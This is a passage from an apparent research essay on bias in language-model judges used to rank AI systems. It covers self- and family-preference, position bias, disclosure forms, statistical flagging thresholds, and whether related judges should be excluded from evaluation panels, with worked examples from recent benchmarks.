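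Most operators can't afford to collect many more human labels, but they can have a second judge, unrelated to any of the candidates, grade every response at low cost. Comparing the two judges' scores for each candidate will show whether the developer's model does unusually well under the developer's judge, though not which judge is right.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, such as essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had treated both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4 scored 96%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic also used judges other than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

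Anthropic published the method and had two more judges grade a sample of the responses. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet on 94% of them and GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar comparison, human graders agreed on only 85%. The check with Opus adds little here, because Opus comes from the same family and was also a candidate. The check with GPT-5, also a candidate, is more useful because GPT-5 and Sonnet would disagree more if each favoured its own developer's models.

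Claude's third and fourth places can't rule out that Sonnet favoured Claude, because Claude might have placed lower under an impartial judge. The gap most open to doubt is the 5 or 6 points between the Claude models and GPT-5, which is about the size of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured on a different task. An overall agreement rate of 92% doesn't rule out such a preference either, for the same reason as in *HealthBench*. It is more useful to know how large the gap is when GPT-5 is the judge.

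### An example disclosure

The table shows what an operator could disclose about one judge in an invented case. A university group has compared six chatbots on 500 questions about mortgages, and one of its judges is Larch 3 Large, made by Larch AI.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Larch 3 Large, release of September 12, 2026, used through Larch AI's online service from October 1 to 9 |
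| Developer | Larch AI |
| Task | Chose the better of two answers, with names hidden and both orders shown; full prompt published |
| Related candidates | Larch 3 Large (same model) and Larch 3 Small (same family) |
| Training-data ties | The developer of Fir 2 states that it trained the model on output from Larch 2. For the other three candidates, no information is public |
| Payments and other ties | Larch AI gave the group $20,000 of free use of its models. No member of the group owns shares in a candidate's developer |
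| Measured bias | Compared with two unrelated judges, this judge raised the win rate of Larch 3 Large by 6 points (95% interval 2 to 10), Larch 3 Small by 4 (0 to 8) and Fir 2 by 1 (−3 to 5) |
| Cross-checks | The two unrelated judges graded every pair. Two mortgage advisers labelled 200 pairs, and the judge's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.51 |
| Effect on the ranking | Larch 3 Large is first with this judge on the panel and second without it |

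Existing guidance covers much of this. Both ISED and Chehbouni and colleagues ask for the judge's version, and ISED also asks for the prompt and the extent of human checks. The line on payments follows the rules that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors. The main additions are the lines on related candidates and training-data ties. The line on related candidates takes a few minutes to complete, because the operator knows which models it tested and can look up who made them.

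The entry for training data should distinguish between "no tie" and "no information". The tie to Fir 2 creates a risk of preference leakage, and the operator can report it only because Fir 2's developer disclosed it. If the operator left the line blank for the other three candidates, readers might assume that those candidates had no such ties. Batzner and colleagues similarly mark unknown settings as missing.

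An estimate of a judge's bias needs an interval. The estimate for Fir 2 is only 1 point, but its interval includes a favourable bias of 5 points. The usual confidence interval around a candidate's score, which ISED wants almost every evaluation to include, does not account for the judge's bias.

The cross-checks should come from the same task. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among the 21 they tested could change by up to 14 positions from one benchmark to another, so good results on chatbot conversations are weak evidence of how well a judge evaluates mortgage advice. They also found two judges in commercial use that gave almost the same verdicts when asked again but had a severe position bias. If an operator reported only that such a judge was consistent, the report would be true but misleading.

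### The limits of disclosure

An operator can disclose only what it knows, and most developers keep their training data secret. Even the developer may not know the data's full history if it bought the data or collected it from the web. Careful disclosure can also make an honest developer look worse than a secretive one. In the example, Fir 2 is listed with a training-data tie because its developer published it, while the other three candidates may have closer ties that nobody has reported.

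A disclosure can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The network warns that providers may serve the same model differently, for instance by compressing it to save money or by limiting how much text it can read. Such changes can alter a model's behaviour without changing its name, so the bias that the university group measured in early October may not apply to the judge that another group uses under the same name in December.

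An operator can partly guard against this by having the judge regrade a fixed set of answers from time to time. Some verdicts will differ anyway, because a model's output varies a little between runs even at the lowest temperature. A much larger change would mean the earlier measurement no longer holds. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers avoids most of the problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them change. The same rule would suit a bias estimate, which could state the model version and task it applies to.

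Some operators also have good reasons to withhold details. A rubric for a test about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and ISED advises operators to share such material only with trusted bodies. But this risk does not justify keeping the judge's identity secret, because knowing its name, its developer and its relationship to the candidates would rarely help anyone misuse a model.

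Even with full information, readers may not know how to adjust the results. If an operator discloses only that the judge and the winner come from the same company, one reader may ignore the warning and another may dismiss the whole ranking. An estimate of 6 points is more helpful, but few readers can work out how it affects a panel's combined verdict, especially when the interval runs from 2 to 10. The last line of the example table shows them how the ranking changes when the judge is removed.

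A long disclosure can make readers trust an evaluation too much. Reuel and colleagues give no grades because they worry that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence that an evaluation was good, when it shows only that someone filled in the form. Similarly, an operator could complete every line of the example accurately and still publish a ranking in which Larch 3 Large comes first because of its own vote. Disclosure lets readers see this problem, but the operator still has to decide whether to count that vote.

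## From a measurement to a flag

An operator needs a rule for calling a judge suspect before it decides whether to count the judge's vote. A flag marks a judge as suspect, either because the judge has a declared relationship with a candidate or because a test found a bias. Measured bias is the harder case, since a judge can produce lopsided results for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answers.

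### Showing each pair in both orders

Answer order is the most common of these reasons, so the operator should first show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes. Awuni and colleagues point out that a high enough reversal rate also reveals the cause.

Suppose a judge prefers A but makes random errors, so that it picks A with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. The winner changes if the judge picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each of these has probability $p(1-p)$, so the reversal rate is

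$$R_{\text{random}} = 2p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A judge that flips a coin reverses half its verdicts, and random error cannot push the rate higher. The limit still holds if $p$ differs from pair to pair, because an average of numbers that are at most one half is also at most one half.

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability $q$. The winner changes if it picks the first position both times or the second position both times:

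$$R_{\text{order}} = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If $q = 1$, every verdict reverses.

Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which random error can't explain. Solving the second equation gives $q \approx 0.88$, so under this model Gemma picked the first answer about 88% of the time. Yi's rate of 53.4% is just above the limit, and with 1,164 pairs the margin of error is about 3 points.

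The reversal rates for Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below one half, so they could reflect either random error or a milder order effect. The direction of the reversals can help separate the two, because random error should favour the first and second positions equally often. The four judges together reversed 55.4% of pairs and picked the first answer in 77.8% of all verdicts. In the other 44.6% of pairs, the same answer won in both orders, so each position won once. If every reversal had favoured the first position, its share of all verdicts would have been $0.446 \times 0.5 + 0.554 = 0.777$, almost exactly the observed share. Nearly all the reversals therefore seem to have favoured the first position, including those by Llama and Qwen.

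Because Gemma's verdicts tend to follow the order of the answers, a Gemma judge will appear to favour its own family if an operator shows each pair only once and usually lists Gemma's answer first. Awuni and colleagues also found that Gemma on its own disagreed with a balanced panel of all four families on 58.3% of comparisons, against 22.1% for Qwen. Most of Gemma's disagreement probably comes from following order, although it looks like extreme family preference.

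Counting reversed pairs as ties cancels the order effect but also dilutes real favouritism. On pairs where the judge named the same winner twice, the average family preference was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 when reversed pairs counted as ties. The higher figure is not a better estimate, because it covers only the pairs with the clearest preferences and includes many more of Qwen's verdicts than Gemma's. Gemma followed the order of the answers but still had the largest family preference of the four, at 8.4 points.

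### Other faults that look like bias

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, so a fair judge should call a tie. By a simple count of false preferences, Llama-3.1-8B named a winner 100% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 99%. But Llama picked the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs, while Qwen picked the same answer in both orders for 27. Only a preference for the same answer in both orders can add up to a lasting bias toward one candidate.

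The "dark current" of the title is a preference between two identical answers, named after the signal that a light sensor gives in the dark. All three judges called a tie on 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, but on 80 pairs of empty or blank answers, Llama picked a winner every time. Llama's false preference rate across both tests is 67%, which would be a poor reason for a flag if the operator rejects blank answers anyway.

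The operator's software can also make a judge look biased. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges debate their verdicts, and their program recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. A judge that formatted its replies badly would have seemed to prefer the first answer. The program did not log these failures, so the researchers could not tell how much they affected the results.

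Google published a method for auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin, it has three parts:

1. Score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
3. Use several judges. Each can score a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, and at least two different models should score the same output so that the operator can see where they diverge.

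Correcting for chance is important because many judges are too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a National University of Singapore study of 14 models, found that judges accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught less than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of outputs are valid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones agrees with the experts 89% of the time, but its kappa is only about 0.25. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61.

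Google's method is a sensible test of competence, but a biased judge could pass it. Repeated scoring detects only random variation, so it would miss the position bias that Norman and colleagues found in consistent judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a harder test of stability, which checks whether a judge stays consistent when the prompt is reworded. That test would also miss a steady preference for one candidate. Comparing two judge models is more likely to expose favouritism, but not if both come from the candidate's family.

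### How many comparisons a test needs

Let $d$ be the average bias divided by its standard deviation across questions. Suppose an operator tests at the usual 5% level and wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a bias of that size. It then needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 1.28}{d}\right)^2$$

questions. For $d = 0.30$ this gives 117. Ansari and colleagues put the figure at about 119 paired observations for their medical study, which used 620 questions.

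Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many comparisons. An operator needs roughly 1,050 comparisons to detect a bias that raises a win rate from 50% to 55%, and about 22,000 to detect a rise of 1.09 points, the median gap between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests 30 to 50 human-rated examples for testing a new judge. With 50 examples, an operator can reliably detect only a bias of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. That may be enough to expose a judge that misunderstands the task, but a modest bias would go unnoticed.

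These figures assume independent observations. Verdicts on the same pair shown in two orders are not independent, so Usami and colleagues use the task, not the individual verdict, as the unit of analysis. An operator that counts every verdict separately will overestimate the precision of its test.

Testing many judges creates the opposite risk. If 20 unbiased judges each take an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is

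$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The operator can bring this below 5% by testing each judge at the 0.25% level. This works even if the tests are not independent, which matters when researchers use the judges as baselines for each other. But the operator needs about 206 questions instead of 117 to keep the same power. Holm's method, which Ansari and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It applies the 0.25% level only to the smallest of the 20 p-values, then 5%/19 to the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

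The operator also has to choose its measure in advance. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured their own answers by rank but not by score, so an operator that tried both measures could report whichever result it preferred for either judge.

### Why significance is the wrong threshold

Correcting for multiple tests does not help when nearly every judge has a real bias. All eight medical judges significantly favoured their own answers, even after Holm's correction. A rule that flags every significant bias would have flagged the whole panel, and removing the flagged judges would have left none.

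A significance test checks whether the bias is exactly zero, so with enough questions it will detect even a trivial one. Qwen 3.8 27B moved its own answers up by 0.32 places over 620 questions, a significant result. In the smaller experiment, which used 100 questions and no scoring criteria, the shift was 0.16 places (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.35), which was not significant. If judges were flagged whenever their bias was significant, an operator could help a judge avoid a flag by testing it on fewer questions.

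A better rule asks whether the bias is large enough to change the ranking. Let $g$ be the gap between candidates $i$ and $k$, and $w$ the judge's share of the panel's vote. Using the candidate-specific bias $d_{ji}$ defined earlier, the judge can reverse their order only if

$$w\,|d_{ji} - d_{jk}| > g$$

The operator should measure $g$ without the suspect votes, because those votes may have created or hidden the gap. The table, where lower places are better, does this roughly for the medical study by leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers.

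| Candidate | Average place, all eight judges | Judge's shift for its own answers | Average place without its own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 4.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 6.61 |
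| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 7.03 |

GPT-5.6 Sol falls from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, because its lead over Sonnet was only 0.09 places and its own vote had moved it up by 0.37. GPT-5.6 Terra had the second-largest bias, but it keeps second place because its nearest rival was further behind. The case for flagging Sol on this panel is therefore good. The case is weak for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose own vote moved it by 0.04 places. If Terra were the only judge, its bias would count in full and the case for flagging it would be much stronger.

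Such a threshold depends on the candidates, so an acceptable judge can become suspect when a close competitor joins the ranking. This is reasonable because the same bias is then more likely to change the ranking. But if two candidates are almost equal, the threshold approaches zero and every judge becomes suspect. The operator should then report a tie instead of looking for a judge without any bias.

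The operator can avoid adjusting the threshold to suit the result by setting it beforehand to the smallest lead it would publish as a real difference. It can then flag a judge if the whole confidence interval for the judge's effect on the ranking lies beyond the threshold, and clear the judge if the whole interval lies within it. Otherwise the result is unresolved. Suppose the threshold in the invented mortgage comparison is 1 point and Larch 3 Large is the only judge. The interval for how much it favours its own answers is 2 to 10 points, so the operator flags it. The interval for how much it favours Fir 2 is −3 to 5 points, so that result is unresolved.

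### Declared and measured flags

When a test is inconclusive, the verdict depends on the burden of proof. A judge fails if the test requires proof that it is sound, but passes if the test requires proof that it is faulty. Usami and colleagues wanted evidence that a judge picks a winner between identical answers less than 5% of the time. In one test, gpt-oss-120b did so on 2 of 102 pairs. The observed rate was 2%, but the upper confidence limit was 6%, so the researchers did not certify the judge. They stress that this does not prove a defect.

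Flagging a judge for measured bias leaves the burden of proof with the critic, while flagging it for a declared relationship shifts that burden to the operator that wants to use the judge. It seems fair to treat related judges differently because they are more likely to be biased, and because the operator can usually choose another judge more easily than a critic can run a thousand comparisons.

A company can evade a declared flag by keeping its training data secret or by giving a fine-tuned open model a new name. A rival can also abuse the system by demanding flags for trivial ties, such as training on the same public web pages.

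Flags based on measurements can catch ties that nobody declared, but whoever designs the test can strongly influence the result. For example, an operator that wants to keep a judge can compare it with other judges that share its preferences, so that the bias cancels out, while a critic who wants it removed can test it on many tasks and publish only the worst result.

Another trick is to make the judge call more ties. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B 204 comparisons in which one answer was better according to the benchmark. Under stricter instructions, its ties rose from 1 to 67 and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, but its correct choices also fell from 168 to 120. A judge that rarely picks a winner has few chances to show bias, but it also isn't very useful. An operator should therefore publish a judge's accuracy alongside its measured bias.

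### When flags expire

A flag based on a measurement applies only to the judge that the operator tested. Usami and colleagues offer tests that work like a datasheet for a judge. They define a judge as a combination of the model version, prompt template, instructions, sampling settings, the program that reads the verdicts and the system that runs the model. If any of these changes, they treat the result as a new judge. Results can also depend on the task. With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner in none of 96 pairs of identical computer programs, although it had done so twice with identical passages of general text.

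Yang, Hou and Yang tested what happens when an operator replaces the judge but keeps the answers, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model, but only 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. A flag on a weak judge could therefore be badly out of date once a stronger one replaces it.

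But an upgrade is no reason to assume that a problem has gone away. Yang, Hou and Yang compared the accuracy of neighbouring versions in 18 cases and found a significant gain after correction in only two, both between the smallest Qwen3 and the next. From the smallest Qwen3 to the largest, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. The study did not measure self-preference, which may change even when accuracy does not.

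A flag for a declared relationship usually still applies after a model is updated, because the new version comes from the same developer. The update may also add a relationship to declare, for instance if a candidate's new version was trained on the judge's output. A flag based on a measurement should expire when either the judge or the candidate changes, because the bias is specific to that pair.

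When a flag lapses, the operator should mark the new version of the judge as unresolved and test it again. Otherwise, a developer could clear its judge by releasing a trivial update. In the reporting form by Chehbouni and colleagues, operators of changing evaluations describe how they plan to maintain or retire them, and they could commit there to a date for the next test.

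## Should a flagged judge be excluded from the panel?

Once a judge has a flag, the operator still has to decide which of its votes to count. It can choose among four rules:

- Self-exclusion: no judge scores its own answers.
- Family exclusion: no judge scores an answer from its own family.
- Full removal: a flagged judge scores nothing.
- Balance: no candidate's family has a dominant share of the judges.

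In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, self-exclusion would remove one of the eight votes on each answer, and family exclusion would remove two. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol entirely would take one vote from every answer, including those of its competitors. Each family has two judges, so the panel already satisfies the balance rule that Awuni and colleagues recommend. Balance offsets opposing preferences, but it doesn't make any individual judge fair.

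### What benchmarks do

In early 2024, most evaluations used a single large model, such as GPT-4, as the judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of three smaller models instead, one each from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI, so that no single family's preferences would decide the result. Judges on the panel were allowed to score their own answers. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, each judge overrated its own answers, relative to human annotators, more than any other judge did. The panel's errors still varied less across candidates than its members' errors did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

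*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models answer 100 dilemmas about personal conflicts and then judge all the answers, including their own. The researchers wanted equal participation because they thought such questions too subjective for any one model to judge fairly. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did, close to the ten expected by chance. The rankings were similar without the self-graded comparisons. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a model has no memory of writing an answer, and said that a ban on self-grading might become the default once models do remember.

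By 2026 some benchmarks barred models from scoring their own answers. One was *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models read engineering diagrams. *CoEval* also bars judges from scoring models in their own family. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research assistant. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also candidates. After seeing the results, Brueckner and colleagues advised that a future edition either exclude candidates from the panel or add enough neutral judges to outvote them.

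Other benchmarks keep related judges and check afterwards whether they affected the results. *CAREBench* uses leading models as judges to get the most accurate grading, even though the same models are candidates. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in a mental-health crisis, uses the panel that agreed best with clinicians. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that discuss images, eleven models judged each other and themselves. The researchers kept the self-votes in the panel's verdicts because ten other judges outvote each one. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how original models' outputs are, has four candidates that share a provider with a judge. None ranked lower when the researchers removed that judge, but this check can't detect score changes too small to affect the ranks.

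### The argument for exclusion

The case for excluding a related judge has four steps:

1. The judge is likely to favour its relatives.
2. The operator can't remove that favour and keep the vote.
3. The remaining judges are just as good.
4. Losing the vote does less harm than the bias.

The evidence that judges favour their own work is good on average but weak for any particular judge. All eleven models in *Composition, Not Conversation* scored their own work higher than their general leniency as judges and general quality as candidates would predict, by 2.6 points on average. In *K-Bench*, two of the judges, Sol and Grok, were also candidates. Brueckner and colleagues measured how far each one scored itself above the other candidates, then subtracted the same gap as scored by the other judges. The result was 0.83 for Sol and 0.11 for Grok on a 10-point scale. If a flag rests on a measurement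 like Sol's, the operator has already shown that the judge is biased. If it rests only on a declared relationship, exclusion will sometimes remove a judge that is impartial or too hard on itself, as nine of the 20 models tested by Yang, Hu and colleagues seemed to be.

Whether an operator can keep a flagged judge's vote without its favouritism affecting the result depends largely on how the operator combines votes. Combining votes can reduce the effect of bias more than hiding names or adding grading criteria, which made little difference in the medical study. The weakest model in *Composition, Not Conversation* gave itself an extra 12.9 points, which would add only about 1.2 points to an average over eleven judges. A majority vote can cancel a single biased vote completely. In *K-Bench*, Sol had the highest average score, but a majority of the judges called Claude Opus 5's work fully successful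 in 75% of cases, against 71% for Sol. When the other two judges accepted Opus's work, Sol's vote against it did not change the result. Neither averaging nor majority voting helps much if most of the panel is related to the same candidate.

Excluding related judges may also make the grading worse, since the strongest models are often both the leading candidates and the judges that agree best with people. *DistressBench* tried all 455 panels of three that could be formed from 15 possible judges, and compared their verdicts with those of three clinicians. The best panel was Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a kappa of 0.732, compared with 0.640 among the clinicians themselves. Eleven of the benchmark's 25 candidates came from the same developers as these judges.

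But the choice of panel mattered little, since even the panel in 308th place had a kappa of 0.718. Verga and colleagues found that their three small models agreed with human annotators better than GPT-4 did on one set of factual questions (0.763 against 0.627), although a better prompt raised GPT-4's score to 0.725. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well a model handled the dilemmas and how well it judged them. An operator with many models to choose from can therefore probably find a good substitute for a flagged judge.

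A replacement may share the flagged judge's faults. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) had four models judge whether replies to patients were suitably cautious. The models each accepted between 66% and 84% of the replies in a sample, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%. Replacing one of these models with another would not have removed the leniency.

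The harm from excluding a judge depends on how many remain. In simulations, Zhao and colleagues found that extra judges added little beyond about nine. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) used models to rule on moves in a wargame. The median of a four-judge panel set the difficulty of each move. Dropping one judge changed the outcome in 3.8% of cases, which shows that no single member controlled this panel. Where a single judge made the rulings, replacing it changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases. The researchers point out that dropping one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only judge, so this comparison is not a fair test of whether panels are more stable.

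### What one vote is worth

Self-exclusion is what drops GPT-5.6 Sol below Claude Sonnet 5 in the medical ranking. The size of such a shift follows from the judge's bias. Let $\bar{r}$ be a candidate's average place over all eight judges, where 1 is best, and $D$ the number of places by which the candidate moves its own answers up. Then

$$\bar{r} = \frac{7\,\bar{r}_{\text{others}} + r_{\text{own}}}{8} = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - \frac{D}{8}$$

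so removing the candidate's own vote adds $D/8$ to its average place, or about 0.37 for Sol and 0.08 for Sonnet. The arithmetic is approximate, partly because the published values of $D$ include a small adjustment for the order in which the answers appeared.

Excluding only a model's vote on itself leaves much of the family favouritism in place. With an average family shift of 1.27 places, removing both votes from a typical candidate's family would move it down by $2 \times 1.27/8 \approx 0.32$ places, while removing only its own vote moves it by about 0.15. The published figures don't show how family exclusion would affect Sol and Sonnet individually.

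Self-exclusion also doesn't help the competitors that a biased judge has pushed down. If Sol moves its own answer up three places, three other answers each drop one place in Sol's ranking, and those lower rankings still count unless Sol is removed from the panel entirely.

### How exclusion can favour a strict judge's own model

Suppose three equally good models, A, B and C, score each other's answers out of 10. Judge A is strict and gives everyone 6, while B and C give everyone 8. If all the votes count, each candidate averages 7.33. Under self-exclusion, the result is different:

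| | Answers by A | Answers by B | Answers by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | no vote | 6 | 6 |
| Judge B | 8 | no vote | 8 |
| Judge C | 8 | 8 | no vote |
| Average | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Model A wins by a full point because it is the only candidate that A does not judge. No judge favoured any candidate, so the rule caused the only unfairness in the ranking. A developer could exploit the rule by supplying an unusually harsh judge.

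The remedy is to estimate each judge's strictness separately from each candidate's quality:

$$s_{ji} = \mu + a_j + c_i + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here $s_{ji}$ is the score judge $j$ gives candidate $i$, $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_j$ is the judge's leniency, $c_i$ is the candidate's quality relative to the others, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is the remainder. The leniency terms add up to zero, and so do the quality terms. In the example, $\mu = 7.33$, $a_A = -1.33$ and $a_B = a_C = 0.67$ fit all six scores exactly with every $c_i$ equal to zero, so the three candidates are tied again.

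This works only if the judges have enough candidates in common. If two models score only each other, a low score could mean a strict judge or a poor candidate, and there is no way to calculate which. In Enginuity, only Claude Opus 4.7 scored GPT-5.2 and only GPT-5.2 scored Claude, but both also scored Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. If GPT-5.2 gave those two models 0.3 points less than Claude did, an operator could add 0.3 to Claude's score before comparing it with GPT-5.2's. With only 60 questions, the size of that adjustment would be uncertain.

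*K-Bench* is a real case in which a strict judge, Sol, is also a candidate. The scores Sol gave averaged 5.37, compared with 6.24 for Grok 4.5 and 6.38 for the third judge, Qwen3.8-Max. The table applies different rules to the published averages for the top five candidates. The values in its adjusted column come from fitting the equation above to the scores of all nine candidates, excluding the related votes.

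| Candidate | All votes | Family exclusion | Family exclusion, adjusted for strictness | Sol removed completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.73 | 8.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.61 | 7.61 | 7.61 | 8.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.46 | 7.60 | 7.23 | 7.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.17 | 7.68 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.96 | 6.81 | 6.95 | 7.36 |

Excluding the votes that judges give themselves or models from their own family increases Sol's lead over Opus from about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Sol gave itself 7.90, less than either of the other judges gave it, so dropping that vote raises its average. Opus's average still includes the 6.40 it received from Sol, although Grok and Qwen gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Luna, from Sol's family, gains even more than Sol and almost matches Opus's score. The rule is meant to stop a model from favouring itself and its relatives, but here it helps both of OpenAI's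 candidates.

Adjusting for strictness cuts Sol's lead to about 0.1, and removing Sol from the panel puts Opus ahead by about the same amount. The results differ because the adjustment treats each judge as equally strict with every candidate. Sol scored Opus 1.8 points below the other judges' average, but it scored Gemma 4 only 0.4 points below. Brueckner and colleagues note that a candidate with low scores cannot be marked down much further, so the adjustment is probably too small for the strongest models. A somewhat larger adjustment would tie Sol and Opus.

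Brueckner and colleagues describe the top of their ranking as unresolved and prefer the neutral judges' order wherever it differs from the full panel's. Qwen, the only judge with no relative among the candidates, also put Opus first, by 0.09 points. However, no human scored any of the work, and Sol may have detected real faults in Opus's work that the other judges missed. If so, removing Sol would make the ranking worse.

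A judge's leniency can matter more than its favouritism. In *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models find research ideas by asking questions, each of three judges scored its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. But one judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored every candidate about 1.2 points higher than the other two did. Removing its vote on a candidate from its own family would lower that candidate's average by about 0.4 points because of leniency and by at most 0.11 because of favouritism. *Re-Search* avoids this problem by leaving out the related judge only when it compares a candidate's scores under two conditions, where the same judges score both conditions and their leniency cancels.

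Afrasyab faced the same difficulty in a study of medical safety. Afrasyab deleted half of the last message in each of 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply had to recognise that information was missing. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Excluding the judge from the candidate's own company changed which model appeared safest. Afrasyab presents this as a check on the results, not as a corrected ranking, because the exclusion gives each candidate a different set of three judges.

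In a regression with separate terms for judges and candidates, judges still favoured their own company's model, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5. To test this, Afrasyab compared the true pairing of judges and candidates with all 24 possible pairings. The p-value was 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 pairings, so stronger evidence would require a larger panel.

Rankings and pairwise choices already remove a judge's strictness, so the medical ranking is better suited to self-exclusion than *K-Bench* is.

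### Removing a judge from a small panel

Excluding a judge can also change what counts as a majority. In *DistressBench*, a reply meets a requirement if at least two of three judges agree that it does. If one judge is excluded, the other two must both agree. A reply that passed by two votes to one may then fail, and no failed reply can pass, so candidates' scores can fall but not rise.

The researchers measured this effect on the 14 candidates with no relative on the panel. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.076 without the Llama judge, 0.061 without Claude and 0.023 without Gemini. Removing a more lenient judge lowered scores more because it removed more favourable votes. An operator that excluded only related judges would therefore penalise Meta's candidates about three times as heavily as Google's, even if no judge favoured any candidate.

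Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, ranked first, and the Llama judge, also from Meta, was the most lenient of the three. Removing that judge lowered Muse Spark's score from 0.884 to 0.815. This drop of 0.069 was slightly smaller than the 0.076 drop for unrelated candidates, so the researchers concluded that the judge had not favoured Muse Spark. The 0.076 baseline may be a little too high for such a strong candidate, which probably has fewer close decisions to lose, so a small amount of favouritism could have gone unnoticed.

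Replacing the whole panel is a better check. The researchers rescored one reply per task from all 25 models with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Large and GPT-5.6 Luna, a panel that ranked 308th for agreement with clinicians. The new judges were stricter, but the top five stayed in the same order and no candidate moved by more than two places. Muse Spark still led without any judge from Meta, although by a smaller margin.

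Replacing a flagged judge for all candidates is usually better than deleting some of its votes, because the panel stays the same size and the same judges grade every candidate. However, the operator must get new verdicts on answers it has already graded, and the new judge must be unrelated to all the candidates that matter. Such a judge may not exist for a leaderboard that includes every large developer.

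### How the panel changes the winner

Awuni and colleagues measured how often the choice of judges changes the outcome of a comparison between two answers. Their reference was a balanced panel with one judge from each of four model families. A panel in which one judge came from the same family as the model that wrote one of the answers gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed the outcome in 2.2% to 13.4% of comparisons, depending on the family.

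These figures show that the choice of panel affects outcomes, but not which panel is right. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, the judges matched them only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common label. Some of the changed outcomes may therefore be corrections.

Their figures for family preference also show that removing a judge entirely can tilt a balanced panel. A family received average support of 0.551 from its own judge and 0.483 from each of the others. Suppose four equally good families are competing, each with one judge on the panel, and the operator removes one judge. That judge's family now averages 0.483, while each of the other families averages about 0.506 because it still has its own judge and two unrelated ones. Removing one biased judge and keeping the other three therefore creates a gap of 2.3 percentage points between equally good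 families.

Family exclusion avoids this when judges compare two answers at a time. If the operator excludes the Qwen and Yi judges from a comparison between Qwen and Yi, the Llama and Gemma judges decide it, and neither is related to a candidate. That leaves a panel of two, including Gemma, which mostly chose whichever answer came first, so the operator would often have only one useful verdict.

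### Judges that match human labels

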